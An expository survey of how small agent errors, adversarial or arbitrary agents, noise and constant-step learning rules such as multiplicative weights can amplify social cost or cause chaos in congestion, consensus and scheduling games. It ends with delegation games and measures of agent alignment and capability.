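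The proof treats each group as a stack of chips, one per member. In a group with price w, the chip at height j has value w/j. When an agent changes groups, the top chip of its old stack moves to the top of the new one, which multiplies the chip's value by at most (1 + ε)². A chip that returns to an earlier position has the same value as before, so loops cancel out. Since there are only mn positions, at most mn moves can contribute to a chip's net gain, however long play continues. With 10 groups, 1,000 agents and errors of 0.001%, the total cost can rise at most about 9-fold, compared with 7.5-fold for exact agents.

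*Algorithmic, Game Theoretic and Learning Theoretic Aspects of Distributed Optimization* (Ehrlich, 2016) removes the number of agents from the exponent. If ε is at most of order 1/m, the exponent grows only with m². This is a large improvement when many agents share a few resources.

In *fair cost-sharing games*, agents choose whole paths through a network and split the price of each link with its other users. The road example is a game of this kind with one agent, so mere improvements can be disastrous. Best responses are much safer if many agents have the same origin and destination. The paths that such a group of k agents now uses cost its average member at most 1/k of the total. An agent that looks for the best path will therefore not open up new links that cost much more than that. Each link can be new only once, so with m links the total cost can rise by at most a factor of

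(1 + (1 + ε)²/k)^m.

For 40 links and 40 agents for each origin-destination pair, this is 3.3, even with errors of 10%. With only a few agents per group, this protection disappears, and errors of a fixed size can move best-responding agents from a nearly optimal equilibrium to a state whose cost is higher by a factor proportional to n.

An agent that compares all its options each time therefore has an advantage over one that takes the first apparent improvement, but the size of that advantage depends on the game. Even in set-covering games, best responses can move the system to a bad state once ε is well above 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 agents.

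### Disagreement that spreads through a network

Misjudgements can also spread disagreement among agents that all want to agree. In a *consensus game*, each agent is linked to some of the others and chooses red or blue. Its cost is the number of its neighbours that chose the other colour. The potential is the number of links between agents that disagree, and the social cost is proportional to it. Exact agents can therefore never increase the total disagreement.

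Now suppose that agents miscount their neighbours by up to 10%. They are arranged in layers, each about 5% larger than the one before, and every agent is linked to everyone in the layers on either side. The first layer has 100 agents, all red, and the next two have 105 and 110, all blue. An agent in the layer of 105 has 100 red neighbours and 110 blue ones, so it should stay blue, but a 10% miscount can make the two colours look equally common. If the whole layer turns red, the links between disagreeing agents are no longer the 100 × 105 = 10,500 behind it but the 105 × 110 = 11,550 ahead of it. The next layer is then in the same position, so red can spread layer by layer, with the number of disagreeing links rising by about 10% each time.

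Only one pair of neighbouring layers disagrees at any moment during this advance. To do more damage, the adversary turns the first layer blue again and sends a blue wave after the red one, stopping it one layer short. It then sends another red wave, and so on, until the layers alternate in colour and every link between layers joins agents who disagree.

The layer sizes determine the amount of damage. Each layer is larger than the one before it by a fraction of about ε/2, so n agents are enough for a final layer of order εn. The last two layers have about (εn)² links between them, and all the layers together have about 1/ε times as many, or εn².

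The waves must also start from as little disagreement as possible. Balcan, Constantin and Ehrlich (2011) showed in *The Snowball Effect of Uncertainty in Potential Games* that the cost could rise by a factor of order n²ε³, but they could not rule out a factor of order n²ε. Their construction started with about 1/ε² disagreeing links. Bai and Sun (2026), in *The Price of Uncertainty for Social Consensus*, found a construction that needs only about 1/ε disagreeing links.

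The construction relies on a group of agents that can change colour at any time. With ε at 10%, each has ten neighbours that are always red, ten that are always blue, and one other. The true count is always 11 to 10, so a 10% miscount can make either colour look like the majority. These agents can keep starting new waves of colour changes forever, without any new disagreement to trigger them. The cost can therefore rise from about 1/ε to about εn², a factor of order n²ε².

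Bai and Sun also prove that no worse outcome is possible. Their proof looks at the first harmful error each agent makes. Before an agent with many links can make such an error, nearly half of its neighbours must already disagree with it, so earlier errors must have produced that disagreement. This limits how quickly the number of links per agent can grow along the sequence. Limiting how fast disagreement grows at each step would not have worked, because an agent with many neighbours can err repeatedly as those neighbours change colour one at a time.

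The two results together cover values of ε down to about n^(−1/4), which is 3% for a million agents. The construction alone works down to about n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, or 0.1% for a million agents. With 10,000 agents and errors of 10%, n²ε² is a million, but the true figure could be much smaller because the theorem leaves out a constant factor.

The harm can be greater still if some links matter more than others. Balcan and colleagues show that in weighted consensus games, n agents with errors of size ε can raise the cost by a factor of (1 + ε)^n, which is about 190 million for 200 agents and errors of 10%.

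### How much depends on the adversary

The adversary in these results decides which agent moves next and how each agent misjudges its costs. Real misjudgements do not come from an adversary who plans a million moves ahead.

Balcan and colleagues take away the first power by letting a randomly chosen agent make each move. This protects a large class of games that they call *β-nice*. Let Δ(S) be the sum of what each agent could save by making a best response alone from state S. A potential game is β-nice if every state satisfies

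cost(S) ≤ β × (lowest possible cost) + 2Δ(S).

In a very costly state, the agents must therefore have a lot to gain by moving. If the cost is more than 2β times the lowest possible, Δ(S) is at least a quarter of the cost. When a random agent makes an exact best response, the potential then falls by at least cost/(4n) on average. Misjudgements can reduce this decrease by at most about 4ε × cost/n, so at least half of it remains if ε is below 1/32, or about 3%.

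Congestion games with affine costs are β-nice with β = 2.5, so the expected cost at any later time is at most 25 times the starting cost, however many moves the agents make. This bound is loose, but it means the expected cost can't grow without limit. Ehrlich proves a similar result for smooth games that have a potential function. For affine congestion games, that result allows errors of up to about 5%.

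Having agents move in random order does not protect them if they accept any improvement. The adversary can make an agent's current action look better to that agent than the alternatives, so the agent does not move. It can do this to every agent it wants to keep in place until the agent it needs gets a turn.

In job scheduling, too, small errors can do damage under random order if they hold the other jobs in place until the right one gets its turn. Balcan and colleagues prove that the cost can still rise by a factor of at least εn/8, which is only 2.5 for 200 jobs and errors of 10%. The schedule described above does far more damage. Whenever the wrong job gets a turn, misjudging each machine's load by at most 10% is enough to keep that job where it is. The right job comes up once in 200 turns on average, so the schedule takes about 40,000 turns instead of 200, but it ends at the same load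 of 12,400. In weighted consensus games, the cost under random order can still rise by a factor of (1 + ε)^(n/2 − 1), or about 12,500 for the same n and ε.

Ehrlich shows that the n²ε³ bound for consensus games holds whatever the order in which agents move, as long as every agent keeps getting turns. The same is true of a somewhat weaker bound for set-covering games. Bai and Sun believe that their n²ε² bound also holds for any order, but they have not proved it.

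All of these results still let the adversary choose the misjudgements, which is a serious limitation. In the scheduling example, the job that has just made an error could cut its cost by about 9% by moving straight back, and only another misjudgement in the right direction stops it. Independent random errors would rarely form such a pattern for long. Balcan and colleagues leave open what happens when the misjudgements are random.

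Bai and Sun suggest that agents may give too much weight to new information. This systematic bias could cause some of the errors that the adversary would otherwise have to choose. In the layered network, every agent that errs overrates the colour that has just arrived, and these errors carry each wave forward. But the bias would not stop the waves where the construction requires them to stop, so it would be unlikely to produce the full n²ε² increase.

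### One agent that acts arbitrarily

The adversary can instead control a single agent completely while all the others judge costs perfectly. In another scheduling example from Balcan and colleagues, 100 jobs are quick on machine 1 and 100 are quick on machine 2. Each job adds 0.01 to the load on its quick machine or 1 to the load on its slow one. The adversary's own job adds 1 to either. When it joins machine 1, the load there rises to 2, so a job on that machine does no worse by switching to machine 2. The adversary's job then moves to machine 2 and causes a job there to switch to machine 1. By repeating this, it can push every other job onto its slow machine and raise the social cost from 2 to 101. Having the jobs move in random order slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

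In set-covering games, one such agent can be just as harmful, but only if the adversary also controls the order in which agents move. Suppose that 100 agents split a price of 100, so each pays 1. The adversary fills another group, which has a price of 99, with enough other members that one of the 100 agents would pay only 0.99 there. That agent switches, the adversary's agent then lures the other members away, and the newcomer has to pay 99 alone. Going back would lower its cost, but the adversary gives it no turn until all of the others have left the original group in the same way. Rejoining that group would then cost 100, so none of them moves. The total cost has risen about 50-fold.

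Ehrlich finds that in consensus games with n agents, B arbitrary agents can raise the cost by a factor of order n√(nB), but no more. Ignoring the constant factor, with 10,000 agents the increase is a factor of one million if one agent is arbitrary and 10 million if 100 are. The factor grows with the square root of B, so the first arbitrary agent adds more to it than any later one, and removing 99 of the 100 would reduce it only tenfold.

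Congestion games again do better. When agents move in random order, β-nice games keep a guarantee similar to the one for misjudgements, provided that adding agents never lowers anyone's costs and that the arbitrary agents account for at most an eighth of the total cost of any state.

### When noise helps

Errors that no adversary directs can help a group by moving it out of a bad equilibrium. In *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, Chung, Ligett and colleagues study an example with two jobs and two machines. Each job has a load of 1 on its own machine and a much larger load, such as 100, on the other. If both jobs are on the wrong machines, neither will move alone, because it would go from a machine with a total load of 100 to one with a total load of 101. The price of anarchy is therefore 100, and it could be any number, because the load on the wrong machine is arbitrary.

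In Chung and colleagues' model, all agents choose at once in every round. Each recalls a random sample of recent rounds and repeats the action that did best in them. Occasionally an agent makes a mistake and acts at random instead. If both jobs make a mistake in the same round, they can swap machines, which lowers their costs to 1. They will then repeat that choice whenever they recall the round. For the pair to leave this good state, an agent would have to recall a sample in which mistakes had spoiled every round, which is much less likely. As mistakes become rarer, the pair therefore spends almost all of its time in the good state.

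A state is *stochastically stable* if the system still spends a positive share of its time there in this limit. The *price of stochastic anarchy* is the cost of the worst such state divided by the lowest possible cost. Chung and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most 2 for two jobs and two machines. For more jobs or machines, they prove a very large upper bound that depends only on the numbers of jobs and machines. They also give examples with m machines in which the ratio is about m.

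These results describe the very long run. If each agent acts at random in 1% of rounds, and half of those random choices make no difference, the two jobs will swap by mistake only about once in 40,000 rounds. The mistakes are also large, because the load on a job that switches alone rises above 100. They help because they are rare and undirected, unlike the constant small misjudgements behind the price of uncertainty.

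Whether noise helps can also depend on how many agents move at once. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2015) considers agents that usually choose the best action and make mistakes less often the more those mistakes would hurt them, as in quantal response. When n agents share the price of a link between the same two points, the worst equilibrium can cost n times the optimum, because no agent will leave an overpriced link unless others leave too. With a little noise, the agents settle on the cheapest link, provided no other link is equally cheap, even when several agents can move at the same time.

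Noise can instead help agents that want to avoid one another. Suppose that 99 equal jobs choose among ten identical machines, so the busiest machine must have at least ten jobs. If jobs move one at a time, noise steers them towards good equilibria, and the busiest machine has at most 1.5 times the lowest possible load in any stochastically stable state. Without noise, the busiest of ten machines can have 1.82 times the lowest possible load in the worst equilibrium.

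If any number of jobs can move at once, however, every allocation is stochastically stable, including one with all 99 jobs on a single machine. All the jobs on a busy machine can move to the same quieter machine together, which leaves their old machine empty, and then all the jobs on other machines can move there. Each job makes an exact best response to the current loads, but the simultaneous moves cause harm. With independent decisions, the chance that so many jobs move at once may be tiny, so the allocation with all 99 jobs on one machine is a poor guide to typical behaviour. But Penna also constructs cases with jobs of different sizes in which even the best stochastically stable state has nearly 1.82 times the lowest possible load. There, noise combined with simultaneous moves drives the agents away from an optimal state that they could have kept by moving one at a time.

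## Learning rules that become unstable as more agents use them

When many jobs switch machines at once, each responds to loads that the others are about to change, so together they can overshoot. Agents that change their behaviour only gradually can overshoot in the same way. A learning rule that brings a small group to equilibrium can therefore make a larger group swing back and forth forever.

Most of the research on this concerns *multiplicative weights*, a standard rule for learning from repeated choices. An agent gives each action a probability. After each round, it multiplies each probability by exp(−ηC), where η is the step size and C is the action's loss in that round, whether or not the agent chose it. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, suppose the loss is travel time in minutes and η = 0.1. If one road took 30 minutes and another took 20, the odds of choosing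 the slower road fall to exp(−1), or 37%, of their previous value.

### When two roads lose their equilibrium

Suppose that drivers choose between two roads every day. If N is the total traffic and x the share of it on the first road, that road takes aNx minutes and the second takes bN(1 − x). Each driver is too small to affect traffic alone. All use the same rule and start with the same probabilities, so x is also each driver's probability of taking the first road. From one day to the next, the odds x/(1 − x) change by a factor of

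exp(−ηN((a + b)x − b)).

The odds stay the same if x = b/(a + b), where both roads are equally fast. This equilibrium is also the best state for the group, so the price of anarchy is 1.

Now let x exceed its equilibrium value by a small amount d. The first road becomes slower than the second by N(a + b)d minutes, which lowers the logarithm of the odds by ηN(a + b)d. A small change in that logarithm changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, and at the equilibrium x(1 − x) is ab/(a + b)². The next day's deviation is therefore

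d × (1 − K), where K = ηN × ab/(a + b).

If K is below 1, the deviation shrinks steadily. If K is between 1 and 2, the drivers overshoot, but by less each day. If K is above 2, they overshoot by more each day and the equilibrium is unstable. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) calls the traffic level at which K reaches 2 the system's carrying capacity.

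With a = b = 1 and η = 0.1, K is N/20, so the drivers lose their equilibrium at N = 40. At N = 30, an excess of one percentage point on the first road becomes half a point on the second the next day. At N = 50, it becomes 1.5 points. The swings stop growing once the share on the first road alternates between x and 1 − x, where

ln(x/(1 − x)) = ηN(x − ½).

| Total traffic N | Share on the first road, on alternate days | Average trip, relative to equilibrium | Average regret, relative to N | Standard bound on that regret |
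|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 42 | 69%, 31% | 1.14 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 86%, 14% | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 93%, 7% | 1.74 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 98%, 2% | 1.92 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

In very heavy traffic, nearly everyone takes one road one day and the other road the next. The social cost is N²(x² + (1 − x)²), which is N²/2 for an even split and N² if everyone is on the same road. Full swings therefore double the social cost relative to an even split, the largest increase possible with two equal roads.

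Chotibut and colleagues prove that the long-run average share on each road is exactly its equilibrium share, however wildly the daily shares vary. A monthly traffic count would therefore show two equally busy roads with equal average travel times, and the daily swings would not be visible.

Drivers who choose their routes without error tend to do well in heavy traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) shows that the price of anarchy approaches 1 in heavy traffic for a broad class of networks. An analyst who looked only at equilibria would therefore be least worried about heavy traffic, where a fixed learning step does the most harm.

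### Whether the drivers are still nearly optimal

If costs lie between 0 and M, a standard bound limits the total regret of multiplicative weights over T rounds with two actions to ln(2)/η + ηM²T/8. Here M is N, the travel time if everyone takes the same road. Dividing by T and by N gives

average regret / N ≤ ln(2)/(ηNT) + ηN/8.

The first term fades with time but the second does not. With η = 0.1, the second term is 0.05 at N = 4, so the rule is nearly optimal whatever the other drivers do. At N = 40 it is 1/2. An equilibrium trip takes N/2, so the bound then allows trips twice as long as those on the best fixed road. The second term reaches 1/2 exactly at the stability threshold only because the roads are equal, but both the bound and the threshold depend on the product ηN, so doubling the traffic is as harmful as doubling the step.

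The bound has to cover every possible sequence of costs, so actual regret is lower. Regret stays at zero up to the threshold, apart from losses while drivers settle down, and rises quickly above it. At N = 50, the average trip takes 37.6 minutes, but a driver who always took the same road would average 25. Each driver's error is therefore large, about a third of their travel time.

The drivers' losses are not amplified either. The group's extra travel time equals the sum of the drivers' regrets, so an amplification factor based on regret is 1. Chotibut and colleagues' formulas imply the same for two unequal roads.

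The instability is therefore consistent with the guarantees for low-regret play, which allow average travel time to rise with regret. At N = 50, the general guarantee for tiny agents limits the average trip to 4/3 × (25 + 12.6), or about 50 minutes, which is no shorter than the trip when everyone takes the same road.

Drivers who lose this much time have a good reason to stop switching, and those who stop also help the others. The average step size determines stability if every group of drivers is evenly split between the roads. At N = 50, the swings would die out if slightly more than a fifth of the drivers stopped switching, with half of them on each road. A program with a fixed step size will keep switching no matter how much time its user loses.

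### Cycles and chaos

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) gave the first proof of such behaviour in congestion games, using only two agents. The agents choose between two roads, the cost of each road is half the number of agents on it, and the step size is equivalent to η = 10. If both agents start with the same probabilities, the update is identical to the one above at N = 50, so their probability of choosing a given road also alternates between 86% and 14%. Each agent's average cost is then 0.88, compared with 0.75 at the randomised equilibrium and 0.5 if they take different roads.

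The step in this example is extreme, since a cost difference of 0.5 changes the odds about 150-fold. With many agents, even small steps can cause instability because the cost differences grow with the traffic.

Unequal roads can produce chaos instead of a regular cycle. If a = 1, b = 3 and η = 0.1, the equilibrium has 75% of the traffic on the first road and becomes unstable at N ≈ 27. At N = 60, the update matches a second example from Palaiopanos and colleagues, who prove that this update has cycles of every length. It also has uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. Changing the share of drivers who take the first road on the first day from 40% to 40.1% changes the share 17 days later from 71% to 19%.

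Chotibut and colleagues prove that this kind of chaos, called Li-Yorke chaos, appears at any uneven equilibrium once traffic is heavy enough. The definition does not require typical starting points to behave chaotically. At some traffic levels, most of them may lead to a regular cycle, though the daily shares still do not settle.

The losses are greater when delays rise more steeply with traffic. Piliouras and colleagues consider two identical roads, each with a travel time equal to the p-th power of its traffic. The even split becomes unstable when ηN^p exceeds 2^(p+1)/p, and as traffic grows further, total travel time approaches 2^p times its minimum, or 16 times for p = 4.

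Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) prove in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that chaos can arise in a large population with strongly aligned interests even when the agents differ, and that every individual can end up worse off. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites work that finds complex behaviour even when agents adjust their learning rates over time. The choice of learning rule matters, though, since *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) finds convergence in large mixed populations that use smooth regret matching.

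Adding agents can also destabilise learning outside congestion games. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studies games with random payoffs and very many actions. In these games, the range of learning parameters that leads to a stable outcome shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Random payoffs lack the structure of most real settings, so this does not mean that every large system is unstable.

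Chotibut and colleagues cite some evidence from more realistic models. In simulations of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks, multiplicative weights and a common variant failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule.

### Unpredictable play in zero-sum games

Learning can make play unpredictable even in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss and total welfare cannot change. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) tracks each player's score for each action, which is the total payoff the action would have earned so far. The paper calculates how the volume of a small set of possible starting scores changes as the players learn.

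In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, the volume of such a set near the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1 + η² each round. With η = 0.001, it doubles roughly every 690,000 rounds, which takes programs playing 1,000 rounds a second about 12 minutes. An observer who knows the scores only approximately will eventually be unable to predict the players' choices.

The general theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, except trivial ones in which each player's best action never depends on the other's. It requires a small step size η, at most 1/512 if each player has two actions, and applies while every action's probability stays above some fixed level. Under these conditions, a small difference in starting scores doubles within a time of order 1/η². Cheung and Piliouras extend the result to players with different step sizes and to some other learning rules.

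These players make only small errors. With η = 0.001, the part of the regret bound for matching pennies that does not shrink over time is only 0.0005 per round. Chaos can therefore coexist with nearly optimal play and no social loss, whereas in the road example even a regular two-day cycle causes a large social loss.

Learning rules can meet stricter standards and still produce chaos. Piliouras and colleagues construct games with six agents and two actions each in which a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights is chaotic. The agents' average regret still falls as fast as 1/T, even when it also counts what they would have gained by replacing one action with another throughout. The chaos arises only when the agents start in matched pairs, and a slight mismatch sends them into one of several cycles.

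### Sudden change when agents explore

Learning agents often try actions that look slightly worse to gather information. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) study agents whose behaviour settles at a quantal response equilibrium. The agents choose more randomly when their exploration rate τ is higher. As τ changes smoothly, an equilibrium can disappear, forcing the agents to move to a very different one.

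One of their examples is the *stag hunt*. Two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. Suppose they start by hunting stag and both slowly raise τ from zero. Solving the equilibrium condition for these payoffs shows that at τ = 0.36 each still hunts stag about 85% of the time. By sometimes hunting hare, each gives up about 0.09 a round, less than 4% of what always hunting stag would earn.

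At τ = 0.37, this equilibrium no longer exists, and the hunters move to one in which each hunts stag only about 2% of the time. If they then stop exploring, they settle on hare and get 1.5 each, half what they got at the start. Neither is making an error, because hunting stag alone would earn nothing. Unlike the drivers, these agents end up much worse off because of errors that were small when the better equilibrium disappeared.

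Exploration can also help. Leonardos and Piliouras describe another game, in which one equilibrium gives each agent a payoff of 1 and the other gives them 1.5 and 1.8. Enough exploration moves the agents to the better equilibrium. In both games, exploration by a single agent is sufficient, and it leads to the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game such as the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium whose action has the higher average payoff against a partner who chooses at random. Hare averages 1.75 and stag averages 1.5. If the agents prefer different equilibria, the result can depend on when and how much each explores.

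Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the gain or loss from exploring can be arbitrarily large, even in two-agent games. A developer who tests one exploration schedule therefore cannot assume that a slightly higher peak exploration rate would give a similar result.

### Smaller steps and their costs

The simplest remedy for the drivers is a smaller step. For two equal roads with a = b = 1, any η below 4/N restores stability, and η = 2/N gives the fastest convergence near the equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues object that, to choose such a step, independent agents would have to know the total traffic and how steeply delays rise. This is a serious problem if p = 4, because the step chosen for the fastest convergence becomes unstable when traffic is 19% above the forecast.

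Agents can take smaller steps than the fastest one. With linear delays, a step one tenth as large still removes 10% of the remaining deviation each day, and 99% of the original deviation in about 44 days. A navigation service that knows roughly how many drivers it serves could easily leave such a margin, but it would respond more slowly when a road closes or demand shifts.

Agents that do not know the traffic level can shrink their steps over time. If η is 1/√t on day t, the equilibrium becomes stable only after N²/16 days. For N = 1,000, this is 62,500 days, or 171 years, but a program that updated every second would reach that point in about 17 hours. Chotibut and colleagues point out that growing traffic can cancel the benefit. If N grows in proportion to √t, with a large enough constant, ηN never falls below the threshold.

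Palaiopanos and colleagues instead use a linear version of the rule, which multiplies an action's probability by 1 − ηC rather than by an exponential. They prove that it converges in every congestion game, even if agents use different step sizes, because each update lowers the expected value of the game's potential function. The proof requires η times the highest possible cost to stay below 1. In the example with N = 50, η would have to be below 0.02, a quarter of the exponential rule's limit of 0.08. The linear rule is therefore safe partly because agents must take smaller steps in heavier traffic, and choosing η requires knowing the highest possible cost in advance.

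The two formulas are nearly identical for very small steps. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) shows more generally that learning rules with the same continuous-time limit can behave very differently when agents update in discrete steps, even in symmetric two-action games. An analysis that treats learning as continuous can therefore miss the instability.

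*Optimistic* updates use twice the latest cost minus the cost before it, which amounts to guessing that the next round will resemble the last. In zero-sum games, this can make multiplicative weights converge instead of spiraling outward, but convergence can be slow. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) proves that, for any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which the optimistic rule is still a fixed distance from equilibrium after that many rounds. The same is true of a broad class of rules that give old payoffs lasting weight.

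In the same stability calculation for the road example, the optimistic update lowers the limit on K from 2 to 2/3, so with η = 0.1 the equilibrium on equal roads becomes unstable at N ≈ 13 instead of 40. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) reports a similar reversal in coordination games, where the optimistic rule spreads nearby starting scores apart and the ordinary rule draws them together. A designer therefore has to know what kind of game the agents are in before choosing between the two rules.

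A recent variant adds an intermediate look-ahead step to multiplicative weights. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports that a large intermediate step makes old payoffs lose influence sooner and speeds up convergence, but adds regret. An agent using a large step would help the group settle, but its own results could be worse in the meantime.

Agents can also forget old payoffs directly. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023) shows that in the two-road game, this forgetting can replace chaos with a regular two-day cycle. It does not restore the equilibrium. If agents shrink the logarithm of their odds by a fraction σ before each update, the limit on K for equal roads falls from 2 to 2 − σ.

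Rewarding agents for keeping their choices random is another way to prevent chaos. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (2026) finds that such a reward reduces chaos in matching pennies and leads the agents towards a fair, stable outcome. But in the stag hunt, such randomness can destroy the better equilibrium.

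## Agents acting for people: errors of skill and errors of objective

In most of the models so far, the agents that make the choices also gain or lose from them. When a program drives a car or books a trip for someone, its score matters only as a guide to what that person wants. Sourbut and colleagues model this with *delegation games*, in which each person leaves all decisions to one agent and the agents play one another. Outcomes are judged by the people's payoffs, although the agents act on their own scores.

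In their example of the two self-driving cars, the passengers value the results differently from the cars (A is the autobahn and B the beachfront road):

| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' scores | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Both cars take the autobahn, and the passengers get 5. If car 1 had taken the beachfront, as its passenger preferred, passenger 1 would have gained 2 and passenger 2 would have gained 3 from the emptier autobahn. By the passengers' measure, car 1 forgoes 2 and car 2 forgoes nothing, but the pair loses 5, an amplification factor of 2.5.

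### Four measures

*Individual alignment* (IA) compares an agent's preferences with those of its person. The same preferences can appear on different scales, so Sourbut and colleagues first convert each player's payoffs u to

v = (u − c)/m,

where c is a central value and m measures the size of what remains after subtracting it. Then

IA = 1 − ½ × distance(v of the agent, v of the person).

Alignment is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. For the cars, Sourbut and colleagues use a simple version in which c is halfway between a player's lowest and highest payoffs, and distance is the largest gap between car and passenger in any outcome. In the order of the table, car 1's scores become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and passenger 1's payoffs become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 4/3, so car 1's alignment is 1/3. Car 2's alignment is 5/6.

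*Individual capability* is 1 − ε, where ε is measured on the 0-to-1 scale that Sourbut and colleagues use to grade skill. A car that takes the autobahn 90% of the time has a capability of 0.9.

*Collective alignment* (CA) compares each agent's preferences with those of the group:

CA = 1 − Σ (m_i/Σm_j) × distance(v of the group, v of agent i).

The collective alignment v is the sum of all agents' u − c divided by the sum of their m's, so agents with more at stake count for more. It is 1/3 for the two cars, because each does best with the autobahn to itself.

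*Collective capability* (CC) describes how much better the agents do together than the worst equilibrium would suggest. Let W* be their highest possible welfare, W₀ their welfare in the worst exact equilibrium, and W_ε their welfare in the worst ε-equilibrium. The agents then achieve at least

W_ε + CC × (W* − W₀).

The definition covers anything that helps agents cooperate, such as messages, contracts or social norms. For the cars, W₀ is 6 and W* is 8. If their individual capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, W_ε is also 6, because a car that strays onto the beachfront only relieves congestion. With a collective capability of ½, the cars score at least 7 in total, and the passengers' total can be anywhere from 5.5 to 10. Even perfect cooperation between the cars does not determine the passengers' total. Both ways of splitting up give the cars 8, but one gives the passengers 6 and the other gives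 them 10.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that fixing any three of these measures does not restrict the fourth. Testing each agent's alignment and skill therefore cannot show how well the agents will cooperate.

### Poor outcomes from perfect agents

People can lose almost everything in the only equilibrium even if every agent is perfectly aligned and capable. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two cooperators get 0.99 each, two defectors get 0.01 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which loses 98% of the range between the worst and best conceivable totals. Other payoffs can bring the loss as close to 100% as desired.

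High collective alignment does not prevent this. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost suitcases. The airline pays both the lower claim, plus $2 for whoever claimed less and minus $2 for whoever claimed more. Their payments never differ by more than $4, so their interests nearly coincide. Yet each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible claims in such games grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches the whole range.

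The players in these two games make no errors for interaction to amplify. A little carelessness about small gains would even help them, because defecting against a cooperator gains only 0.01 and undercutting a claim of $100 gains only $1.

A third proof, using a game like the A/B game, shows that a slight lack of skill can also ruin a group whose exact equilibrium is ideal. With only actions A and B, an agent that plays B against B has a capability of 0 on the paper's scale, so the proof needs a third action, C. If C always gives its player 0, each agent's capability is 0.99, because B earns 99% of what A would earn against B.

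### How each error enters the welfare bound

Sourbut and colleagues combine the measures in a bound on how far people fall short of their highest possible welfare. In terms of total welfare, it is

loss ≤ 4K Σ M_i(1 − IA_i) + r[(W₀ − W_ε) + (1 − CC)(W* − W₀)] + R.

M_i is the size m of person i's payoffs, and K depends on how distance is measured (K is 1 if distance is the largest gap). The factor r converts agents' scores into people's payoffs. The remainder R arises when this conversion rate differs between agents, as it does for the cars. R is zero if the rates are equal or all the agents have the same preferences.

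Losses from wrong objectives, lack of skill and poor cooperation therefore add up. Each person's stake multiplies the misalignment of that person's agent, and r multiplies the other two losses, but no term multiplies misalignment by lack of skill. Halving every agent's misalignment halves the first term, but halving ε may barely change W₀ − W_ε, because W_ε can be close to the worst possible welfare even when ε is tiny. In a two-agent game that is approximation-stable with a small Δ, however, W₀ − W_ε must also be small.

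For the two cars, the first term is 4 × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6), or about 4.7, and the other terms add 2.7. The resulting limit of 7.3 is useless because the passengers cannot lose more than 7. They actually lose 5.

The bound can also attribute a loss to the wrong cause. Suppose both agents in the A/B game have the stray bonus of 0.0002 for B described earlier. Each agent's alignment is then about 0.9998 and its capability is 1. But both playing B is now an exact equilibrium of the agents' game, and if they settle there, the people get 0.02 instead of 2. The misalignment term is less than 0.001. The bound attributes nearly all of the loss of 1.98 to poor cooperation, because the agents' own scores would also have been much higher if both had played A, even though removing the stray bonus would make both playing A the only equilibrium.

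A separate result bounds the welfare lost to conflict between the players. If everyone could have their favourite outcome at once, total welfare would exceed the highest achievable level by at most K Σ m_i(1 − CA). For the cars, the gap is 12 − 8 = 4, which is equal to this bound.

### Experiments and estimation

Sourbut and colleagues tested these relationships on random games. They varied one measure at a time, kept the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games with about ten outcomes at each step. They averaged the people's welfare over all unrandomised outcomes consistent with the agents' capabilities. Welfare rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1. The bounds became looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

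Part of this result follows from the definition of collective capability, which determines which outcomes enter the average. Averages over random games also provide little information about rare games in which a tiny error is ruinous.

Measuring alignment from limited data is fairly easy, since an observer can compare the agent's score and the person's payoff in the outcomes that occur. Measuring capability is harder because it requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved. Sourbut and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. Dividing the lowest observed welfare by the highest then gives an upper limit on collective capability, and a similar ratio gives an upper limit on each agent's skill. In tests on 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes, estimates of alignment were far more accurate than estimates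 of capability.

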